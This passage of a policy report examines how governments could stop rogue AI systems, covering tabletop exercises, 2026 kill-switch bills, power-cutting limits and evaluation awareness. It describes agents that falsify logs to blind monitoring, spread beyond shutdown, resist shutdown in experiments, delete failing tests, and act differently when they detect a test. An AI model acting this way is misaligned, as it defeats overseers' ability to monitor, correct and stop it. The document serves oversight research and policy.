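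The scenario closest to a mass shutdown is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that 50 people took part. Seven were current or former senior US decision-makers, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. The third group consisted of eleven analysts and one official, while the fourth had only officials. Participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

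In the first turn, players learn that a huge cyberattack has struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. Players must decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

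All four groups wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and the government would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches inside the machines, since an attacker might already control the software. Two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights of putting such switches in so many products. Michael Vermeer, a co-author of the report, told Hall that a company can simply unplug a cable, but the players wanted to shut down systems that other people owned.

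Players also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. Without one, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. These sectors are far too broad to use as targets, because nobody would want to switch off all of healthcare to protect it. Players expected their emergency measures to seriously affect the economy and society, but could not estimate the effects and asked for more information.

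A broad shutdown could also weaken the defence. In every group, some players argued that the country would probably need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. All the groups wanted backups for critical infrastructure, and one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications as well. In two groups, players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, because civilians might also destroy equipment that the country needed for its recovery.

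Smith and colleagues concluded that the government needs to be able to find out quickly who or what is behind an attack. Players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help if a rogue AI was. Smith and colleagues also saw a need for faster analysis of AI models, more resilient infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems.

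Players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and they counted isolating data centres that might be compromised as one. That label is questionable, because people could die if an isolated data centre ran an ambulance service's dispatch system, and the players had no way to check whether it did.

### The game based on AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a forecast in which AI systems help to build their successors and surpass humans by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity, and the AI Futures Project built a game to explore others. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a session that begins in January 2028, when a leading US company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, China, the company's leaders and safety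 team, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and decides whether disputed actions succeed, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen. Dice determined the AI's values. It was not evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

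Another player's account, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, describes a session in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. The AI openly went rogue, and the players took a few months of game time to shut AI down internationally by unplugging the servers. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers, and the players lost.

Even if the players unplugged only the servers that ran AI, programmers, hospitals and claims departments around the world would have lost their AI tools for months. The account mentions only one such loss. The players had also switched off the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one, much as RAND's players might have done if they had shut down everything they suspected.

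The defeat in Washington is weak evidence about real shutdowns. At the end, the players largely agreed that the rogue AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so the result partly reflected their own opinion. The shutdown took a few months, which may also reflect the length of a turn. A game that moves forward a month or more at a time can show whether governments agree to a shutdown, but it will skip over events that happen within a day, such as a hospital running out of dialysis fluid.

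Results also vary with the scenario. One person played two other versions. In one, the US government led an international pause and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the cautious power but had less leverage, and the AIs won easily. One session of each is not enough to show that American leadership made the difference, since the players and the AI's goals may also have differed.

### Exercises published in 2026

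*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, held with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Although this crisis starts with misuse, a cabinet could still have to consider stopping the model. A government that had backed FlowGPT might also be using it in its own departments, so ministers could depend on the model themselves.

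RAND has run another of its scenarios more often. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Stopping the AI would do little about a virus that was already spreading, so the scenario is less useful for planning a shutdown.

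OpenAI told Curi that it does not treat the scenarios in its own exercises as inevitable. It does not appear to have published any findings from those exercises.

### What the games are evidence of

These exercises are good at revealing where officials lack authority, contacts or information. If experienced officials want to shut down a fleet of delivery robots and none of them knows whom to phone, the real government may well have the same problem. Someone can check by asking the relevant departments the next day.

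The games cannot show how likely the emergency is. Rogue agents attack Los Angeles in every run of RAND's Robot Insurgency, so repeating the game would not show whether such an attack will ever happen. Surveys can collect opinions about likelihood. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Such opinions may be affected by the games themselves, because people who have just spent two hours imagining a robot insurgency may think one is more likely.

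The games also cannot show how a real system would act. RAND's designers wrote the agents' behaviour in advance. The agents have spread around the world by the second turn, whatever the players did in the first, so the exercise cannot test whether an early shutdown would have worked. In the AI Futures Project's game, a person chooses the AI's actions, and Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his. A player could also give the AI an ability that no real system would have, and the facilitator would then have to rule on the move within minutes.

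The organisers can reply that they run the exercises to prepare people rather than to predict events. Smith and colleagues expect AI policy to develop mainly in response to crises, because nobody can foresee the details, but they argue that governments can still make contingency plans. The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) similarly advises facilitators to bring out trade-offs and gaps in governance instead of seeking one correct answer.

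Repeating a game with different players can test this reply, because they should keep finding the same gaps if the gaps are real. All four Robot Insurgency groups doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, even though one group was made up of officials and another almost entirely of analysts. The doubt is therefore less likely to have come from one cautious person or one profession.

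But the groups also played the same scenario, with only small changes between runs, and discussed courses of action that RAND had prepared. In RAND's summary of the first turn, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems, so it is not very surprising that every group wanted one. The players' doubts and requests for more detail are better evidence, because they concern things that the scenario did not supply.

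Repeating an exercise also helps to find problems that only some groups notice. One group in four raised the failure of ordinary communications. If each group has a 25% chance of raising a particular problem, the chance that no group raises it is 75% with one run, 32% with four (0.75⁴) and 6% with ten. Organisations that can run several short exercises should therefore vary the players.

More runs will not help if RAND keeps inviting people with the same gaps in their knowledge. The serving officials came from the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, finance and commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues do not mention anyone who runs a hospital or a water company. Such a person could have answered some of the players' questions about shutdowns on the spot.

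Preparation also requires some prediction, because governments can't afford to prepare for everything. A manual backup for a water plant would help in an ordinary cyberattack or software fault, so it can be worth buying even if rogue AI is very unlikely. Some players also suggested attacking the agents with electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Adapting such weapons for use against rogue AI would be hard to justify without estimating how likely that emergency is and what else the pulse would destroy.

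### Giving the players a dependency map

RAND plans to run the scenario again and may give players new capabilities, or prepared playbooks to criticise. A dependency map would suit these reruns because the players have already asked for much of the information it would contain. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), recommends mapping dependencies and preparing safe fallbacks, and warns that a map of physical connections alone would miss shared models, software and data.

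Suppose engineers find rogue agents in a data centre that serves a large city, and need to disconnect it for 48 hours to remove them. In an ordinary exercise, an adviser might warn the players of "significant disruption to essential services". With a map, the adviser could hand them this list instead:

| Service that would stop | Hours until serious harm | Hours needed to prepare a fallback |
|---|---|---|
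| Ambulance dispatch | 2 | 5 |
| Water treatment | 12 | 10 |
| Hospital pharmacy orders | 36 | 24 |
| Payroll | 120 | None needed within 48 hours |

Players can see that losing three of these services would cause serious harm within 48 hours. Staff could prepare the fallbacks for water and pharmacy orders in time, but the one for ambulance dispatch would be ready three hours too late. If staff start preparing now and the engineers wait three hours before disconnecting the data centre, all the fallbacks will be ready in time.

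In general, the shortest wait that avoids harm from the disconnection is

wait = the largest value, over all the services, of [ hours needed to prepare a fallback − hours until serious harm ]

or zero if no value is positive. This assumes that staff can prepare all the fallbacks at the same time and that each one works well enough to last until the data centre returns.

Waiting may be too dangerous. If the number of infected computers doubles every hour, there will be eight times as many after three hours. The players must choose between letting the agents spread and leaving the city without a safe dispatch service for three hours. They might look for another option, such as borrowing dispatchers from a neighbouring city. Although the map doesn't settle the decision, it lets the players discuss specific effects on ambulances and computers instead of how bad "significant disruption" might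 be.

The organisers should also leave a service off the map and reveal it in an inject, because real maps are incomplete and players might otherwise learn to trust the map too much. The hours would also be guesses unless somebody had tested them in a shutdown drill, so a range would be more honest. If the ambulance service could manage for somewhere between one and four hours, the shortest safe wait would have the same range.

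A more serious objection is that a map of a city's essential services, showing how long each can survive without its computers, would help an attacker and might help a rogue AI. Officials could reduce the risk by keeping the map offline and giving each team only the part it needs. They would need an offline copy anyway, since the agents might have disabled the network.

RAND could test whether a map changes what players do by giving one to a random half of the groups and the usual vague warning to the rest. Suppose 40% of the groups without a map prepare fallbacks before ordering a shutdown, compared with 80% of those with one. By the same calculation as for the colonoscopies, RAND would need about 20 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 40 runs, fewer than the 52 it held in about a year. If the map raised the share only to 60%, RAND would need about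 94 groups of each kind.

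## The 2026 kill-switch proposals and the limits of cutting power

The officials who took part in RAND's robot exercise wanted to shut down systems that other people owned, but doubted the government could do it. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed giving governments a clear legal power to stop AI systems in an emergency. The proposals deal mainly with who may give the order, and would do much less to protect people who rely on those systems.

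The US government can already take some models offline, as it did when it used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5. Days later, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). New laws could supply that framework, but in October Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) found it still unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

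### The federal bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Under the text Lieu published, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut a model down. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then act through the director of CISA, which held the 2024 tabletop exercises.

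The bill covers a system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that few companies would reach that threshold (*AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*). If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model would be exempt at launch because it had earned nothing the year before. A model that a company kept for its own staff also seems to fall outside the bill. The Secretary would update the definitions every year and could close such gaps.

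The Secretary could give an order after any of these incidents, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- it sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
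- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

An unintended goal is a much lower threshold than ten deaths. A programming agent that deletes a failing test so that its code appears to work might meet it. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, so one deleted test shouldn't lead to a model being shut down. However, the bill ties proportionality to the nature and immediacy of the incident and doesn't mention the harm that stopping the system would do.

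The Secretary would have to consider that harm earlier, when writing the rules about which shutdown capabilities companies must maintain. At that stage, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But an estimate made once a year may be badly wrong on the day of the order, for instance during a hurricane.

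After an order, the company would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. A company often can't do this well, because it sees requests from a customer's software but not who relies on that software, such as a dialysis clinic. The warning would also come too late for the clinic to build a fallback.

The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would then have five days to reply. If the Secretary didn't reply, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. For the insurer whose backlog grew by 7,000 claims a day, a week's wait would leave 49,000 claims unprocessed. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Customers would have no right of appeal under the bill, although a hospital might lose far more from the order than the company would.

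The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown order and no conditions for restarting a system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so a restart would at least be possible. Companies would also have to maintain the ability to stop a model, and officials would check afterwards that an ordered stop had happened. The bill does not require drills, but CISA would publish voluntary standards on shutdowns and could use them to recommend drills.

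A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but the bill has no penalty for stopping more than necessary. A company unsure which accounts an order covered would therefore be tempted to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### California's order and the bill Newsom vetoed

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also dealt with the effects of a shutdown. The Legislature passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to build a way to shut them down promptly, taking into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

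SB 1047 gave that duty to the developer, whereas the federal bill gives it to a government department. The developer knows who its customers are, but the department knows more about which hospitals and power companies matter most in an emergency. Neither bill would require the two to combine what they know into a dependency map.

Newsom objected in 2024 that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. The federal bill has the same weakness. It would not cover a cheap model that dispatched ambulances, however much harm the model did.

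On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order told state agencies to speed up two new laws on independent auditing of AI and set up a group of experts to advise on further measures. It did not give anyone the power to stop a model. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names the group's four members and lists a required emergency shutoff among the proposals they would consider.

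The recommendations followed on 18 November. They would require companies to write shutdown protocols and have them verified, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state would use this power when companies refused to contain a system themselves.

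| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state, if a company refuses to act |
| Systems covered | Over $100 million of computing, and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Large AI systems |
| Effects on dependants | Considered when writing the rules, not for each order | Not in the governor's summary |
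| Practice | None required | Developers must demonstrate that they can shut a model down |
| Restart | No conditions | Not in the governor's summary |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours |

California's demonstration is the closest thing to a required drill, but it might show only that the model stops. A developer could switch off a test copy that nobody was using and learn nothing about the effect on customers. If the state also asked a few volunteer customers to run on their fallbacks for an hour, the demonstration would show how well those fallbacks work.

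The shorter reporting deadline would also help dependants. An official who hears about a hijacked agent after two days may still be able to stop it by blocking a few accounts. After 15 days, the agent may have spread so far that only a much wider stop would work.

Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. Lieu said in an interview posted by his office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that he wanted Congress to pass his bill by the end of the year. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Lieu will have to introduce it again. California's legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, told Johnson that he would move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

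### Matching the stop to the incident

Whoever gives the order also has to decide how much to stop. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) sort the options into *intervention levels* in *AI Kill Switches*, written for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The levels range from the software that lets an AI system act to the chips and buildings it runs on. Each has an *intervention owner*, the organisation with technical control at that level, which may not be the company that developed the AI.

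Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. The network and hardware examples in this table come from CSET. The first row describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that appears in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Halt one request | Halt a whole company's account |
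| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre |

Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials need to find out before ordering a stop:

- where the incident is coming from
- which measure, or combination of measures, would end it with the least disruption
- who controls that measure, and how to contact them
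- how to check that it has worked

Finding the least disruptive measure is the hardest part, because a small intervention can do more harm than a large one. Blocking a single internet address may cut off all of a hospital group's traffic, while shutting down a whole data centre that is only training a future model may disrupt no one outside it. Officials therefore need a dependency map to rank the options, and the network company that owns the switch may not have one.

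Suppose 200 criminals are using a model through some of its one million business accounts. The company's detector flags 90% of the criminals and 0.5% of everyone else. Blocking the flagged accounts stops 180 criminals but also cuts off about 5,000 innocent customers. A full shutdown would stop the other 20 criminals too, but would cut off another 995,000 innocent customers, or almost 50,000 for each extra criminal. That could still be right if one of the 20 were close to making a biological weapon. If they were running a payment scam, the company should block the flagged accounts and keep looking for the rest.

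The company can reduce the harm further by checking whether the 5,000 include hospitals or utilities before it blocks them. It can do that in minutes only if it marked those accounts before the attack.

CSET also points out that an agent that escapes without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once. There may then be no list of accounts to block.

### Why cutting the electricity may not stop the AI

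*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, sets out six steps: monitoring, voluntarily revoking the agent's access, having the developer shut down the model, having the data centre's operator shut down the building, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting electrical power. Colgan and colleagues put power last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough today.

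The scenario is deliberately modest, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

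The earlier steps fail for ordinary reasons. Nobody can revoke all of the agent's access because it has created new credentials and no complete list of them exists. The model's developer can't switch the agent off because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help much either. The mid-sized firm could carry out the order, but the bill probably would not cover it because it is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the agent. The developer might be large enough for the bill to cover, but it has no way to carry out the order.

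Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut power could fail. For example, investigators may not be able to find the building. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so it can be done at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Legal and institutional uncertainties could also delay the order. They consider going through the courts more realistic than cutting power.

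Even if a government cuts grid power to the right building, the agent may keep running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection. Operators install this equipment to survive power cuts, and it works equally well when the cut is deliberate.

Other people may therefore lose power before the AI does. Suppose a utility can disconnect a data centre only by switching off a line that also serves a clinic. The data centre has generator fuel for 48 hours, and the clinic has batteries for two hours. If the utility cuts the line at noon on Monday, the clinic loses power at 2 p.m., while the AI agent can run until noon on Wednesday, or longer if a fuel lorry arrives. Officials could send police to stop the lorry and switch off the generators, but police inside the building could switch off the agent's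 machines directly and leave the clinic's power on.

A large disconnection can also disturb the wider grid, which has to match supply to demand continuously. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators kept it stable by reducing generation. Disconnecting several such clusters at once would be riskier.

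If 40 firms rent space in a data centre, cutting all power to stop one of them eventually stops them all. The operator can usually switch off one tenant's machines instead. A court order to the operator is therefore likely to do less harm than an order to the utility, and backup power would not keep the tenant's machines running. Getting the order would still take time, as Colgan and colleagues note, so lawyers should draft the request in advance.

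Forcing network companies to disconnect the building is also difficult, since one missed connection may be enough to keep the agent online. If eight companies each have an independent 95% chance of blocking all their connections, the chance that all eight succeed is only about 66% (0.95⁸). Each company would need to be 99.4% reliable to raise that chance to 95%.

After the machines were stopped, the utilities and hospitals would still have to find and delete the agent's accounts on their systems, in case another copy was running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an agent can move before officials find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to stop it, and everyone else in the building would still lose service.

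### What drastic global options would do to everyone else

In a 2025 analysis for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined what governments could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. They might consider shutting down the internet, releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue AI, or even exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disabled electronics below.

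A global internet shutdown would disrupt hospitals, payments, deliveries and emergency services all at once. After UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare, hospitals could still email and phone one another. Many of those workarounds would fail in a global shutdown, and the people trying to remove the AI would lose their usual way of sharing instructions.

An electromagnetic pulse could do lasting damage. In 1962, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific knocked out street lights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away. Societies now rely far more on electronics. A pulse could destroy large grid transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. People would die without water, refrigeration and medical care, while some well-protected data centres might keep running.

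Programs built to find and disable the rogue AI would have to enter and change other people's computers. A program that misidentified a hospital's scheduling agent as the rogue AI could halt the hospital's appointments. If the programs also spread by themselves, officials would need a way to stop them too.

Rehearsal could not make the electromagnetic pulse or a global internet shutdown an acceptable response to anything less than a threat to humanity's survival. These options are mainly a reason to prepare to stop an AI system while it still runs in a few known places.

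### Broad powers and rehearsed measures

Supporters of broad legal powers argue that a company may be unable or unwilling to stop its own model. One supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. A company that expects to lose a fortune from a shutdown may also delay while other people are harmed. Rehearsal alone would not change that incentive, and none of the measures the company has practised may suit a real emergency.

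The main argument against a broad power is that it encourages officials to shut down too much. An official who leaves a dangerous model running may face blame for every victim, while the harm from a shutdown is spread across thousands of customers and much harder to see. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that the federal bill had raised concerns about whether businesses could keep operating.

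The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and predicts that the switch itself would cause disaster. That seems exaggerated, but criminals could forge a shutdown order and cut off every hospital that used the model. Companies should confirm any order through a separate channel, and a tabletop exercise could include a forged one.

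A legal power to order a full stop and a set of rehearsed, narrower measures can work together. Suppose a full stop would cost $50 million and a narrow one $1 million. If the narrow stop fails, officials find out an hour later and order a full one, but by then the attack has done an extra *H* million in damage. Let *p* be the chance that the narrow stop works. Trying it first is cheaper on average if

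*H* < (50*p* − 1) ÷ (1 − *p*)

If the company has never practised the narrow stop and it works only 30% of the time, officials should try it first only when an hour's delay would cost less than $20 million. If practice raises the success rate to 80%, the limit rises to $195 million. Practice therefore allows officials to spare most customers even in fairly serious attacks. The calculation assumes that the full stop always works at once, which the Brown study gives good reason to doubt. But it also assumes officials can tell within an hour whether the narrow stop has worked, and an agent that falsifies its logs could delay them much longer.

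The law should therefore keep the full stop for cases where delay would be too dangerous, and require companies to practise smaller stops. Congress could add this to the federal bill without weakening the Secretary's power. The bill could require companies to mark the accounts of hospitals, utilities and emergency services, and to rehearse a narrow stop with some of those customers each year. An order could expire after three days unless the Secretary renewed it with a written estimate of the harm from continuing the stop and the harm from lifting it. The Secretary could then issue the first order within minutes, and customers would not have to wait for the company to appeal before anyone considered how the stop was affecting them.

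Customers can also act before Congress does. According to TechTarget, some companies are already adding provisions like kill switches to their contracts with AI vendors. A hospital could also ask for a phone call before any shutdown that the vendor can safely delay, access to an earlier model, and a yearly test of switching to its fallback.

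## What drills can show about a system that adapts to them

A hospital that tests its fallback every year assumes that its AI system will act the same way in a real shutdown as in the test. That assumption is reasonable for most equipment, but Volkswagen's diesel engine software acted differently during official tests for years, and language models can now often tell a test from real use.

Suppose an insurer tells its AI claims agent to write notes on all its unfinished claims before staff switch it off. If the agent writes full notes in a drill but leaves claims out in a real stop, the drill will make stopping look less disruptive than it is. Models have also resisted shutdown in some experiments, and doing so in a real stop would be a worse failure than writing poor notes.

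### Cars that passed in the laboratory and failed on the road

The Volkswagen group sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, tested cars on a kind of treadmill and published the speed patterns they would follow. Volkswagen admitted in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice that its engineers had designed the software to recognise those patterns. During a test, the software limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. On the road, it weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

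More tests of the same kind would not have helped. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the EPA was already testing cars in use and had found nothing wrong.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route. Its results showed that a diesel could meet the limit on most ordinary roads and that the road test wasn't simply too harsh.

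The researchers also drove the second car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington state. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady speed, so the car would have passed a road test made up only of such stretches. An organisation that moves its drills from a test copy to the live system should likewise vary the hour, the workload and the reason for stopping.

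In 2012 parts began to fail in some Volkswagen cars, and engineers suspected that the software was staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They made the cars start in road mode and used the steering wheel's angle to help detect tests, since drivers do not steer during a treadmill test. Volkswagen later installed this update in cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that it was meant to improve the cars. The software could then detect the tests more easily, even though the tests had not changed.

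Regulators still had to find out what caused the discrepancy. They confronted Volkswagen with the road results in May 2014, but the company gave false explanations and carried out a recall that achieved little (Daly and Krisher, 2015, *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*). It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 models. That month the EPA wrote to manufacturers, warning that it might also test cars in any conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The letter did not list the extra tests, so engineers could not design software around them.

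The comparison with AI is limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, possibly from clues its developers never considered. But the researchers detected the cheating by measuring the exhaust, which did not depend on what the software reported. A shutdown drill can also use measurements that don't depend on the AI system's reports, such as the number of claims staff finish.

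### How well language models recognise a test

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it, and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it up to five questions, such as whether somebody was likely to use the answer or only to score it. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models tested from Anthropic,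 OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Today's leading models are newer than all 12, so they may well do better.

Tests of agents seem easier to recognise than tests of chatbots. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, models scored up to 0.95 at recognising tests from transcripts of agents at work. On chats, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and people scored 0.81, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. People scored an almost perfect 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so those tests must have looked quite artificial.

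A model that answers correctly when asked whether a transcript is a test might never consider the question during its own work. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Models can also score well by using the wrong clue. In one comparison, all six models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use, so they might partly be recognising Claude's style. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in their ratings.

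Some of the apparent awareness may just be familiarity with benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines this possibility in 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. If models mostly recognise the format of benchmark questions, live drills should be harder to spot, because a drill such as withdrawing an insurer's agent from real customers doesn't use that format. But nobody appears to have measured how well models recognise a shutdown drill.

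Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra puts less of its reasoning into words.

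Some test results are already hard to use because the model recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results gave little evidence either way, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

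### Whether recognising a test changes what a model does

A model can recognise a test and still behave the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often models complied with requests when someone seemed to be observing them and when nobody did. Only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1%.

It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in experiments on eight open models that a model's remarks about being tested have little effect on what it does. When they inserted such a remark about a third of the way through a model's written reasoning, its answers hardly changed. However, the models rarely gave unsafe answers even without the remark, so it could not have made them much safer.

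In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment that points the other way. Anthropic weakened some of the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. This is consistent with the model having behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. But the signals may also have had other functions, and weakening them could have made the model behave worse for a different reason.

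Both results could be right, because what a model writes about testing may differ from what it has detected. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined kept an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless programming habit more often in tests than in real use, then regenerated the models' reasoning until it no longer contained any detectable mention of testing. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. The experiment shows that the behaviour can persist after mentions of testing are removed, but not how common this is, because the models were trained to behave this way.

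An organisation should be cautious about a vendor's claim that its model never mentioned being tested. The model's behaviour is better evidence, if the organisation can compare how it behaves in drills and in real stops.

### What 60 clean drills are worth

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A short calculation shows how quickly this evidence weakens when a model can recognize tests.

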